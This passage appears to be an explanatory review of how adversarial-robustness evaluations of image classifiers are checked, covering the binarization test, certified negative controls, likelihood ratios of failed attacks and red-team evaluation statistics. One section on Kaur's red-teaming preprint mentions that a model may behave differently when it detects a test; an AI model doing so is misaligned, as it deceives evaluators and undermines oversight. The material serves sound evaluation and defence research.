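The replacement attack was a version of PGD with two objectives. It raised the classification loss and, at the same time, pulled the image's features towards those of an ordinary image that the detector accepts. One way to write such an objective is

$$\max_{x'}\; L(x', y) - \lambda\,\|\phi(x') - \phi(x_r)\|^2,$$

where $\phi$ gives the features, $x_r$ is the accepted image and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. This attack scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

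Both of the test's warnings were correct and came before anyone had a working attack. Two correct warnings are weak evidence by themselves, because most defences of this kind had turned out to be breakable, and a critic who distrusted every new one would also have been right twice. The change in scores is stronger evidence. The scores rose from 0.04 and 0.26 to nearly 1 after the researchers repaired specific faults in the attacks, whereas that critic would have rejected the repaired attacks too.

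### Why two faulty evaluations passed

EMPIR, by Sen and co-workers, classifies images with several networks that store their numbers at different levels of precision. Its developers' attack was sound and got a perfect score on the binarization test, but the evaluation code mistakenly made it move each image away from the label the classifier predicted rather than the true label.

The mistake has no effect on images that the classifier gets right, because the two labels are the same. When the classifier gets an image wrong, the attack pushes the prediction away from the wrong label and may push it to the right one. The evaluation then counts the image as robust, although the classifier had misclassified it before the attack. If a share $m$ of the clean images is misclassified and the attack corrects a share $c$ of those, the reported robust accuracy is too high by $mc$. With $m = 0.25$ and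 $c = 0.4$, the error is 10 percentage points.

The binarization test can't reveal the fault in EMPIR's evaluation. The test's readout classifies every clean image correctly by construction, so the predicted and true labels always match on the control. Zimmermann and colleagues compare their test to a unit test, which checks one component of a program, and the fault to an integration bug, where a correct component receives the wrong input.

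A small addition would probably expose this bug. The evaluator could keep the altered classifier, which puts the clean image in class 0, and set the true label to 1. The image is then misclassified before any attack, so a correct evaluation counts it as broken. An evaluation that attacks the predicted label would push the image from class 0 into class 1 and count it as robust. The addition needs no further training, but nobody seems to have tried it.

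Feature scattering, by Zhang and Wang, passed instead because its controls were too easy. Random guessing broke more than 75% of the altered classifiers, even after Zimmermann and colleagues increased the number of inner samples from 999 to 9,999. They suspect that a much larger number would make the test hard enough.

That may not be the most efficient remedy. By the rough calculation earlier, 200 random guesses from inside the ε-ball would beat 9,999 inner samples only about 2% of the time. The other 200 guesses came from the corners of the ball, where no training sample had label 0. If these corner guesses account for most of the successes, an evaluator could make the control harder by also labelling some random corners 0. This is a conjecture, because the paper doesn't report the two kinds of guess separately.

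Whether feature scattering counts as a false pass depends on the rule. It passes if the only requirement is a score of at least 0.95. The full procedure also requires the score to be substantially higher than the R-ASR, which was above 0.75. That margin is hardly convincing, so someone who followed the full procedure should have called the result inconclusive.

The number of guesses also mattered, because using more of them exposed the weakness of the control for feature scattering. Suppose all the controls for this defence were equally easy to break and 400 guesses broke 75% of them. A single guess would then succeed about 0.35% of the time, and 100 guesses would break only 29% of the controls. An evaluator who matched the number of guesses to a 100-step attack, as the procedure suggests in principle, might have seen a comfortable gap and accepted a faulty evaluation.

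### Attacks that broke a defence and still failed

Four improved attacks broke their targets but scored below 0.95: those against mixup inference, the restricted hidden space, adversarial interpolation and honeypots. These failures could be seen as false alarms, since the attacks were strong enough to break the defences. Zimmermann and colleagues call these re-evaluations suboptimal in the main text, which makes the failures correct, but label the same points "false negatives/non-conclusive test results" in an appendix caption.

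An attack can be strong enough to refute a claim but too weak to measure robustness accurately. To refute a claim of 60% robust accuracy, an attacker only has to break clearly more than 40% of the images. To show that the true figure is 8%, the attacker would have to find an adversarial example for every image that has one. The binarization test is closer to the second task because it requires the attack to find a small planted target nearly every time.

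For the restricted hidden space defence, Auto-PGD's result of 8.16% robust accuracy was enough to discredit the original claim, but the stronger FAB attack left only 0.71%. If Auto-PGD was the improved attack that failed the test, the test correctly indicated that 8.16% was still too high.

For the other three, nobody has published such a clear answer:

- Mixup inference: the developers of the improved attack had said themselves that someone could strengthen it further, which supports the test's verdict. However, this defence is randomised, so even an excellent attack would have lost points if some planted examples stopped being adversarial on later runs.
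- Adversarial interpolation: the improved attack was one of the standard attacks in Croce and Hein's set, and nobody had adapted it to the defence. The controls for this defence contained ten planted examples instead of one, which should have made them easier, so a failure is more likely to reflect a weak attack.
- Honeypots: Zimmermann and colleagues take the imperfect score as a hint that a more powerful attack remains to be discovered. They didn't go on to find it.

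At most three of the thirteen improved attacks may therefore be false alarms. A stronger attack in any of those three cases would show that the test result was correct, but failing to find one wouldn't prove a false alarm, just as a failed attack doesn't prove robustness.

### What eleven out of thirteen is worth

The test caught eleven of the thirteen faulty evaluations, or 85%. With so few cases, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 98%, so the results are compatible with a test that misses anywhere from about 2% to 45% of faulty evaluations. If feature scattering counts as inconclusive, the rate becomes eleven out of twelve, or 92%, with an interval from about 62% to almost 100%.

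Even these intervals assume that the thirteen evaluations are a random sample of faulty evaluations, which they aren't. The researchers could run the code for each defence, and someone had found a fault in each evaluation. Faults that are harder to find may also be harder for the test to catch. Zimmermann and colleagues also already knew that other researchers had broken most of the defences when they adjusted the difficulty of the controls. They kept nearly all settings the same across defences, which limits how much this knowledge could have influenced the results.

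The detection rate alone doesn't show that the test is useful, because a test that failed every attack would also have caught all thirteen faulty evaluations. Comparing the original and improved attacks gives better evidence, because the defence stays the same and only the attack changes. The verdict changed for seven defences, each time from fail to pass. If verdicts were unrelated to attack quality, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and all seven would change from fail to pass with probability $1/2^7$, or about 0.8%.

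For two of the seven, the researchers built the improved attack themselves after seeing the original fail, so they may have kept improving it until it passed the test. Without those two, the probability is $1/2^5$, or about 3%. The test's result does seem to depend on how good the attack is.

The study doesn't show how the test treats a sound evaluation of a robust model, because every defence in the sample fell well short of its claims. Zimmermann and colleagues name adversarial training and its variants as the only general-purpose defences that had held up by 2022, but they didn't run the test on a standard adversarially trained network with an attack that most researchers trust. If such an attack often failed the control, honest developers would spend time repairing attacks that already worked.

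The workshop paper says the test would potentially have prevented the publication of eleven broken defences. The final version concludes, more cautiously, that the test could have revealed eleven weak evaluations. The later claim is easier to defend, since preventing publication would also have required the developers to run the test, believe a bad result and keep working on their attack.

### Use of the test since 2022

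Few evaluations published between 2023 and 2026 seem to report a binarization test score. The clearest example of one that does is the 2024 re-examination of Ensemble Everything Everywhere by Zhang and colleagues, in which the defence's original AutoAttack evaluation passed only 60% of the tests. The stronger attacks that reduced robust accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 also reduced it from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar photograph dataset with 100 classes.

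Most of the failed evaluations in the 2022 study used attacks that the developers had chosen or programmed themselves. Here AutoAttack, a widely trusted set of attacks, failed the test, and the adaptive attacks confirmed that it had missed most of the vulnerable images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that running AutoAttack isn't enough.

A test score doesn't measure how far a robustness estimate is off. AutoAttack scored 0.60 and overestimated robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 51 percentage points. The attack on the teacher-guided curriculum scored far worse, at 0.04, but its error was only slightly larger, at about 59 points. The attack on ML-LOO scored 0.26 and was off by at least 87 points. Planted examples differ from real ones in number and position, so an attack that finds 60% of the planted examples may find a much smaller share of the real ones.

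This example is weaker evidence that the test has spread, because two of the paper's seven authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had helped to develop the test. The paper also omits two numbers that would have made the result easier to judge, the R-ASR and the score of its own improved attack. Without that score, we don't know whether the attack that broke the defence would have passed the test.

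Other researchers have kept using older checks. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) looks for gradient masking by comparing black-box with white-box attacks, plotting the loss around images and raising ε until robustness almost disappears. Black-box attacks did better than AutoAttack against two competing defences, CAAA and SODEF, which is a sign that their gradients are masked. The paper's own defence showed no such sign, but as with parametric noise injection, that doesn't rule out masked gradients.

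*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on classifiers that read marked ballots, relied on the unlimited-budget control. With ε at 255/255, robust accuracy should have been 0%, but one iterative attack left it at 16% on a small network. The researchers concluded that the gradients were masked when the attack used the cross-entropy loss, and they set out to improve their attack. This control takes little work, but it was sufficient here because the attack failed so badly.

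*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) tested its malware detection defence with attacks that use no gradients. These succeeded 18.7% to 31.5% of the time, similar to or less often than the gradient attacks, and the paper takes this consistency as evidence of genuine robustness. But the rates could also be similar because both kinds of attack were weak. One gradient-free attack, Square, succeeded 24.3% of the time after an average of 2,847 queries. A planted control with known adversarial examples would have helped show whether the other 75.7% of attempts failed because of the defence or because of the attack.

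Sometimes a faulty evaluation fails checks that are much simpler than the binarization test. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) listed seven ways in which the evaluation of a defence called Sabre departed from the 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues. For example, 100 steps of PGD had left higher robust accuracy than a single-step attack, which suggests that the longer attack wasn't working. The evaluation also included no attack adapted to the defence and no test with parts of the defence removed. If developers overlook warnings in their own results, a more elaborate test won't help unless reviewers ask for it.

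Some work on evaluation methods has gone in other directions. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) presents AttackBench, which runs existing implementations of gradient attacks under the same conditions and ranks them by how close they come to the best result. The ranking helps evaluators avoid poor code, but it can't guarantee that the top-ranked attack will work against a new defence with an unfamiliar obstacle. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a framework with more than 50 attacks that screens models for masked gradients before running the attacks that need the most computation. The paper's review of related work covers AutoAttack, randomised defences and jailbreak testing, but doesn't mention the binarization test.

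The code repository that Zimmermann and colleagues released with the paper is another modest sign of limited uptake. By April 2025 it had 18 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again, and three forks, which are copies that others make to work on. Researchers can use the code without starring or forking it, so these numbers don't show how many have used it.

The effort the test requires may have discouraged some developers, especially those whose defences need a specially designed control. Some may also have left it out because it can lose them a publishable result, and reviewers are unlikely to question its absence as long as they don't expect a score.

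## Robust models as controls, and how much a failed attack proves

Positive controls can expose an attack that succeeds too rarely, but not an evaluation that reports success too often. A program that printed "broken" for every model, without examining any, would pass every positive control. To catch this kind of error, evaluators need a negative control, which is a model known to be robust within the stated limit. If an evaluation reports a break on that model, the evaluation probably contains a bug.

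Researchers often leave out robust models. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, reviewed 30 software-engineering papers on tools that generate or select test inputs for neural networks. Twenty-two used only non-robust models, two used weakly protected ones, and the other six appeared before robust models were publicly available. Ghamizi and colleagues object mainly that attacks succeed more often on non-robust models, which makes the tools look better than they are. Without robust models, researchers also can't detect a tool that reports errors where there are none.

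### How false breaks arise

The most direct cause is a perturbation that exceeds the limit. The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues gives the example of a defence claimed to be robust to changes of up to 1.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm, the straight-line distance. An attacker who changes each colour value by up to 0.1 may learn something useful, but hasn't necessarily refuted the claim. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by 0.1, the $\ell_2$ distance is $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$, well over the limit.

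Evaluators can also mistake natural errors for successful attacks. An attack that changes nothing appears to succeed on every image the model already misclassifies. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) reports results for a CIFAR-10 network that misclassified 72.93% of the images without any attack and 76.52% under PGD. PGD added 3.59 percentage points of error, so reporting a 76.5% attack success rate would overstate its effect by a factor of about 21. The robust accuracy of 23.5% is correct, because natural errors count against the model, but readers also need the clean accuracy to see what the attack contributed.

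According to Carlini and colleagues, many papers count an attack as successful only if the model classified the original image correctly, while some accept any change of label. Under the looser rule, an attack succeeds even if it changes a wrong label to the correct one.

Wrong labels can produce false breaks in three ways. The dataset may contain a mislabelled picture, so the model's right answer counts as an error. The evaluation code may pass the wrong labels to the attack, for instance by numbering classes from 1 instead of the model's 0. Or the perturbation may change the picture so much that the original label no longer applies, and then failing to give that label is hardly a fault in the model. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read a handwritten digit after changes of 0.3 per pixel, whereas changes of 0.2 make most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

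A reported break is easier to check than a failed attack because it produces an image that the evaluator can save and test separately, as Zhang and colleagues did with their corrected attack. A negative control tests the whole evaluation at once, before anyone has to inspect thousands of images.

### Models whose robustness is known exactly

The simplest negative control is a classifier that always answers "cat". On a test set with ten equally common classes, it gets 10% of the images right, and no perturbation can change any of its answers. A correct evaluation must therefore report a robust accuracy of 10%. A lower figure suggests that the labels are wrong, and a 90% attack success rate shows that the evaluation counts the model's ordinary errors as successful attacks. But this control can't reveal an attack that exceeds the perturbation limit, because even an oversized perturbation doesn't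 change the answer. Detecting that fault requires a control with adversarial examples just outside the limit.

A linear classifier has them, and a short formula gives their distance. Suppose the classifier computes a score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and chooses a class by the sign of the score. Changing every value by at most $\epsilon$ can move the score by at most $\epsilon \sum_j |w_j|$. Ignoring the ends of the colour scale, the distance to the decision boundary is therefore

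$$d(x) = \frac{|s(x)|}{\sum_j |w_j|}.$$

An invented image with two values, $x = (0.5, 0.4)$, has a score of 0.6 under $s(x) = 2x_1 - x_2$. Its distance to the decision boundary is $0.6/3 = 0.2$, so an attack with $\epsilon = 0.1$ must fail. But an attack that runs in stages can still report a break if it wrongly measures each stage's changes from the previous stage's output, as the first version of Zhang and colleagues' attack did. The first stage moves the image to $(0.4, 0.5)$, where the score is 0.3. The second moves it to $(0.3, 0.6)$, where the score is 0. The third moves it to $(0.2, 0.7)$, where the score is −0.3, and the program reports a break at three times the permitted distance.

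For a neural network, the evaluator needs a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no image within ε of a given image gets a different label. A certificate covers only that one image, as Carlini and colleagues stress, so the evaluator should use only certified images for the control. Some verification methods are incomplete, meaning they leave some robust images undecided however long they run. A complete method eventually finds either a certificate or an adversarial example for every image.

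Tjeng and colleagues built a complete verifier for networks made of linear steps and ReLUs, units that pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. They translate the network into a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let a ReLU have input $z$ and output $y$, and suppose $z$ must lie between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$ for every permitted image. With a switch $a$ that is either 0 or 1, the constraints are

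$$y \leq z - l(1-a), \quad y \geq z, \quad y \leq u\,a, \quad y \geq 0.$$

If $a = 1$, the first two constraints force $y = z$. If $a = 0$, the last two force $y = 0$. The solver then searches the ε-ball for an image on which some other class scores higher than the true one. Any such image is an adversarial example, and if the solver proves that none exists, the original image is certified.

The difficulty depends on the number of switches, because the solver may have to try both settings of each. A ReLU needs no switch if its input keeps the same sign throughout the ε-ball. In one small network for the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, an average of only 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs needed a switch. The verifier settled every image in the test set in about ten hours, or 3.5 seconds per image.

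For this network at ε = 0.1, exactly 438 of the 10,000 test images (4.38%) had a misclassified point in their ε-ball, and the other 9,562 were certified robust. If an evaluation reports a 5% error rate under attack on these images, at least 62 of its 500 breaks are false.

If an attack contradicts a certificate, there is a bug, but it may be in the certificate's proof. Carlini and colleagues include the condition "if the proof is correct" when they describe what a certificate guarantees. Checking the attack's image shows whether the certificate is wrong. It is wrong if the image lies within the limit and the original model misclassifies it.

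Incomplete verification methods can also supply negative controls, though often only for smaller perturbations. On small networks with ordinary training, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified distance from earlier incomplete methods was less than half the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. An attack that wrongly exceeded its perturbation limit by half could pass such a control because it would still find no adversarial example.

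### Exact verification as a measure of attack strength

A complete verifier also finds the images that an attack should have broken. Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with the verifier's results on five MNIST networks for which they had determined whether every test image was vulnerable. The last column below gives the share of vulnerable images that PGD broke, excluding images the network misclassified without an attack.

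| Training method | ε | Errors without attack | Errors under PGD | Exact worst case | Share PGD found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For provable robustness | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 89% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 88% |
| For provable robustness | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 82% |
| For provable robustness | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 79% |
| For provable robustness | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 57% |

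At ε = 0.4, an evaluator who relied on PGD would report a robust accuracy of 61%, ten points above the true figure of 51%. None of these networks was designed to mask gradients, so PGD can miss a large share of vulnerable images even without deliberate masking.

Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable images by the distance to their nearest adversarial example and ran PGD once on each image from a random starting point. PGD nearly always succeeded when that distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε. In their explanation, PGD succeeds only if it starts in a region from which the gradient leads to an adversarial example, and this region tends to be smaller when the nearest example is far away. They point out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have many adversarial examples at distances just below ε, which would make it look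 robust to PGD when it isn't.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured the distance to adversarial examples instead of attack success rates. They tested an attack by Carlini and Wagner that looks for the closest adversarial example rather than any example within a fixed limit. They ran it on ten MNIST digits, targeting each of the nine wrong labels. Starting from each result, they used a verifier called Reluplex to check whether a closer example existed, and repeated the check at different distances until they knew the minimum to within 0.001.

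Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the verifier finished 38 of the 90 searches on an ordinary network and 81 of 90 on an adversarially trained one. In the finished searches, the attack's average distance was 0.042 on the ordinary network, where the true minimum averaged 0.038, and 0.211 on the adversarially trained network, where the true minimum averaged 0.193. The attack was fairly close on average, within about 12% on both networks, but in many individual cases the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one it found.

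These errors matter when the limit ε falls between the distance to the nearest adversarial example and the distance to the one the attack finds. If those distances are 0.193 and 0.211 for some image, an evaluator using ε = 0.2 would wrongly count the model as robust on that image. More random starts may not solve the problem. Carlini and colleagues found that random steps before the search helped little. A small step towards the true nearest example led gradient descent straight to it, but an attacker can take that step only if they already know where the example is.

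An image with a known minimum distance can serve as both kinds of control. An attack must fail when the limit is just below that minimum, and an adequate attack should succeed when the limit is somewhat above it. Each verified distance applies to one target label, so the evaluator has to use the smallest of the nine for an attack that accepts any wrong label.

Verified networks are poor substitutes for most real defences. The networks in the 2017 Reluplex study had fewer than 100 hidden units. Tjeng and colleagues handled a CIFAR-10 network with more than 100,000 ReLUs, but its natural error rate was 73%. Passing a control of this kind shows that the attack code stays within its limit and handles labels properly. It provides little evidence about whether the attack can cope with the obstacles in a large, unusual defence.

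### Why adversarially trained models are weaker negative controls

Adversarially trained models are closer in size and accuracy to the defences that people want to test. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote in 2022 that certified defences were not yet as robust as adversarially trained ones. But the evidence that an adversarially trained model is robust is usually that good attacks have failed on it. If a new attack reports more errors, it may contain a bug or be better than the old attacks.

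Adversarial training made small networks more robust on average, but not on every input. In the 35 cases that Reluplex settled for both the original and the adversarially trained network, training increased the average distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Carlini and colleagues could therefore conclude that the training had done more than defeat current attacks on these inputs. In seven of the 35 cases, however, the nearest adversarial example was closer after training, by 12.8% on average.

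Verification can also leave gaps. Tjeng and colleagues adversarially trained a second MNIST network with the same architecture as the one for which they had settled every test image in ten hours. With a limit of 20 minutes per image, they could only show that the second network's worst-case error rate at ε = 0.1 was between 4.21% and 7.21%. They had neither an adversarial example nor a certificate for the remaining 3% of images. About 546 of the network's ReLUs needed a binary (on/off) variable, compared with 121 in the first network, and the average time per image rose to 136 seconds. A reported break on one of the unresolved images wouldn't contradict any proof.

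The size of the discrepancy can still be informative. Suppose many strong attacks have left a model with about 48% robust accuracy. A new evaluation that yields 46% may have found better adversarial examples, but a result of 0% is more likely to come from a bug, and the evaluator should measure the saved images before announcing it.

### The likelihood ratio of a failed attack

Two probabilities describe how an evaluation behaves on the two kinds of model:

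- $q_1$ is the chance that it reports a break if the model is vulnerable.
- $q_0$ is the chance that it reports a break if the model is robust.

The evaluator must first define "vulnerable" and "break". For instance, a defence might count as vulnerable if its true robust accuracy is at least ten points below the claim, and the evaluator might report a break if the measured robust accuracy is at least ten points below it. The evaluator then misses a vulnerability with probability $1 - q_1$ and reports a false break with probability $q_0$.

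Let $V$ mean that the defence is vulnerable, $R$ that it is robust, and $F$ that the attack failed. A failed attack has probability $1 - q_1$ if the defence is vulnerable and $1 - q_0$ if it is robust. Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of evidence on a probability, then becomes

$$\frac{P(V \mid F)}{P(R \mid F)} = \frac{P(V)}{P(R)} \times \frac{1 - q_1}{1 - q_0}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio of a failed attack. A ratio of 1 means the failure is no evidence of robustness, and a ratio near 0 means it is strong evidence.

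Suppose that before the attack, an evaluator thinks a new defence has a 90% chance of being broken, or odds of 9 to 1. This is pessimistic but reasonable, given the record of published defences. If the attack fails, the probability changes as follows.

| $q_1$ | $q_0$ | Likelihood ratio | New odds of broken to robust | Probability that the defence is broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1/9 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
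| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5/9 | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 2/3 | 6 to 1 | 86% |

Even in the best of these evaluations, a failed attack doesn't settle whether a defence is robust. With $q_1 = 0.5$, the attack misses half of all vulnerable defences, so its failure is only weak evidence of robustness. With $q_0 = 0.85$, the evaluation detects nine out of ten vulnerable defences but also reports a break on most of the robust ones. Because it rarely reports a failed attack on either kind, a failure hardly helps to tell them apart.

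A high $q_0$ weakens the evidence even more when the evaluation reports a break. The ratio for that result is $q_1/q_0$. With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, a reported break raises the probability from 90% to 99%. With $q_0 = 0.85$, it rises only to 90.5%.

For image classifiers, evaluators can bring $q_0$ close to zero by checking every adversarial image they report, but this alone doesn't make a failed attack much more convincing. With $q_0 = 0$ and $q_1 = 0.9$, a failed attack lowers the probability only from 90% to 47%. To lower it to 5% with a single failed evaluation, $q_1$ would have to be at least 99.4%.

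### Kaur's proposal for reporting both rates

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same ratio to red teaming, in which testers try to make an AI model produce harmful output. The July 2026 preprint comes from the research group at the security company APIsec. Its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and the example rates are invented. Kaur's contribution is to ask laboratories to publish the numbers others would need to judge how much a failed attack proves.

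Kaur wants evaluators to measure $q_1$ on a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, and to name that model in the report. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds on them. The preprint gives no count for this claim, but a preliminary review of nine public disclosures found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

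A high success rate on the control isn't enough to make a failed attack strong evidence. Kaur calculates that five independent failures of a procedure with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.85$, as in the last row of the table, are weaker evidence than one failure of a procedure with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$. The evaluator therefore has to report $q_0$ too. It is harder to estimate because it requires a model known to be acceptably safe, and in jailbreak tests the estimate also depends on the errors of automated graders. If only an upper bound on $q_0$ is available, using it is conservative, since a higher $q_0$ makes a failed attack weaker evidence.

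A fixed list of prompts can have very little power to distinguish models. Suppose an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model to one in 2,000. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answer, the likelihood ratio is

$$\left(\frac{0.999}{0.9995}\right)^{520} \approx 0.77.$$

The 520 clean answers would lower a prior probability of 90% only to about 87%. Kaur calculates that it takes about 4,400 such prompts to provide as much evidence as one failed campaign with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$. The same 520 clean answers are stronger evidence when the harms are more common. With rates of one in 100 and one in 200, they give a ratio of about 0.07.

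How strong the evidence for a decision must be depends on the cost of being wrong. Kaur considers a regulator who judges releasing an unsafe model to be 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay. If the regulator starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, they need a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less, which takes three independent failed campaigns with a ratio of 1/9 each. If they start from a 90% probability that it is unsafe, they need four.

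All of this assumes that $q_1$ is the same for the control and the target. Kaur warns that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The $q_1$ measured on the control would then be too high for the target, and the failed attack would prove less than the formula indicates.

### Counting independent trials

If $n$ evaluations fail independently, their likelihood ratios multiply, and the combined ratio is

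$$\left(\frac{1 - q_1}{1 - q_0}\right)^n.$$

Evaluators can easily count too many trials. In Kaur's example, an expert sends a model 100 probes, choosing each one after seeing the previous answer. This counts as one trial because the probes depend on one another. A second trial would require starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first.

Counting the rounds of one campaign as separate campaigns can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a whole campaign has $q_1 = 0.5$ and $q_0 = 0.1$. If it fails, a 90% prior that the defence is broken falls to 83%. An evaluator who counted five rounds of that campaign as separate campaigns would get a likelihood ratio of $(5/9)^5 \approx 0.05$ and a probability of 32%. The defence would then seem more likely to be robust than broken, without any further evidence.

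The same applies to gradient attacks on image classifiers. If a defence makes the gradient zero everywhere, 20 random restarts of PGD all fail for the same reason. Two different attacks that both use that gradient are also likely to fail together. The evaluator should treat attacks that are likely to fail together as a single evaluation and measure how often the set as a whole succeeds on the controls.

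The controls themselves are a sample, so the measured $q_1$ is uncertain. Suppose an evaluation breaks all 20 of 20 independent vulnerable models. If its true miss rate is $m$, the chance of seeing no miss is $(1-m)^{20}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14.$$

So $q_1$ could be as low as 0.86. With $q_0 = 0.1$, a failed attack would then lower the probability that the defence is broken from 90% to 58%. An evaluator who assumed $q_1 = 1$ would conclude that the defence was certainly robust.

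The bound on the miss rate shrinks slowly. It takes 59 controls without a miss to reach 5%, and 299 to reach 1%. For a failed attack to lower the probability that a model is broken from 90% to 5%, the detection rate must be 99.4%, and establishing that would take more than 500 controls. The same calculation applies to $q_0$, so an evaluation that reports no breaks on 20 robust models could still have a false-break rate of 14%.

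### Why a test score is not q₁

The binarization test uses 512 altered classifiers per defence, but a perfect score does not supply those 500 trials, because $q_1$ concerns how often the evaluation detects vulnerability across different defences. All 512 classifiers have the same feature extractor, and the same code attacks them all, so they provide repeated measurements on one defence.

The two numbers also measure different kinds of success. Suppose a defence with 90% clean accuracy is reported to have 80% robust accuracy but is completely vulnerable. An attack that breaks only half of the correctly classified images lowers measured robust accuracy to 45%, which refutes the claim. If the attack did the same to every vulnerable defence, its $q_1$ would be 1, even though its success rate per image was 0.5. Conversely, an attack may break every correctly classified image on one vulnerable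 defence and none on another, which gives it a $q_1$ of only 0.5 across the two.

For the same reason, evaluators can't use the score to correct a published robust accuracy. Let $c$ be the clean accuracy, $r$ the measured robust accuracy and $s$ the test score. The attack broke a share $c - r$ of the test images. If it found real adversarial examples as often as planted ones, the true share of correctly classified but vulnerable images would be

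$$v = \frac{c - r}{s}.$$

The original evaluation of the teacher-guided curriculum by Sarkar and co-workers, with its score of 0.04 and measured robust accuracy of 60.15%, shows where this goes wrong. With a clean accuracy of 80%, the formula gives $v = 0.1985/0.04 \approx 4.96$, which would mean that 496% of the test images were vulnerable. Since $v$ can't exceed $c$, the answer is impossible whenever

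$$c > \frac{r}{1 - s} = \frac{0.6015}{0.96} \approx 0.63.$$

Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers easily exceed 63% clean accuracy. With their repaired attack, Zimmermann and colleagues later found that almost every image was vulnerable. At 80% clean accuracy, the original attack would therefore have found about a quarter of the real vulnerabilities, roughly six times the share it found in the test.

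## Whether planted weaknesses stand in for real ones

A planted adversarial example is a useful control only if an attack's result on it predicts how the attack will do against a defence's natural adversarial examples, which nobody planted. An attack that misses a planted weakness will probably miss natural ones too, but an attack that finds it may still miss them. Software engineers, who plant bugs in programs to check their tests, also rely mainly on the tests' failures to find them. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (Görz, Mathis and colleagues, 2023) explains that engineers expect tests that overlook synthetic bugs to overlook real ones as well.

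### What a failure and a success each prove

Failing the test is strong evidence against an attack if the control is fair, meaning no harder to break than the real defence would be if it were vulnerable. For example, with the teacher-guided curriculum, the same repairs to the evaluation code let the attack pass the test and break the defence. Whatever had made the attack miss planted examples had also made it miss natural ones. An evaluator can support the claim that a control is fair by showing that another attack passes, as FAB did for the restricted hidden space defence.

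Passing the test proves less than failing it. Zimmermann and colleagues call the test a necessary condition and say only that an attack which passes "might be powerful enough". An invented attack shows how weak a passing attack can be. It computes the gradient once, at the clean image, and tests only the corner of the ε-ball in the direction of the gradient's signs. In the earlier two-dimensional example, it jumps from $(0, 0)$ to the planted corner $(1, 1)$ and succeeds. If a control's score is linear in the pixel values, no image in the ball scores higher than the corner this attack tests, so the attack passes every such control. The control's R-ASR can still be close to zero, because blind guessing would rarely find that corner.

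Now suppose the real defence misclassifies the image only where $x_1$ lies between 0.3 and 0.6. The corner attack tests $(1, 1)$, gets the correct label and counts the image as robust. PGD with steps of 0.25 in the same direction would reach $x_1 = 0.5$ at its second step and find the error. A defence could behave this way if it used a detector that rejects strongly perturbed images but accepts moderately perturbed ones. The binarization test does not check whether an attack can find such errors, because it labels the inner samples 0, which pushes the adversarial region towards the edge of the ball, where the corner attack is applied.

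A bug could have the same effect. If the code that plants the corner and the code that picks the attack's starting corner use the same random seed, the attack may start on the planted example and score 1.0 without taking a step. A random attack with a different seed would find almost nothing, so the gap between the two scores would be misleadingly large. Using separate seeds for planting the corner and starting the attack prevents this.

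### Seeded faults in software

Software engineers have measured how well planted faults predict real ones. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus sign. Engineers run their tests on every mutant and count how many the tests detect.

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared mutants with 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five open-source programs, using both developer-written and automatically generated tests. Tests that run more of a program tend to find more faults of every kind, so the comparison accounted for code coverage, the share of the program that the tests execute. The correlation between detecting mutants and detecting real faults was statistically significant, independently of coverage.

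For 73% of the real faults, the test that exposed the fault also detected mutants that the other tests had missed. This is encouraging because most mutants change a single line, while real faults often span several. For the other 27%, improving the tests to catch more mutants would not necessarily have exposed the fault. Some of these faults came from choosing the wrong algorithm, which no small change to a correct program imitates.

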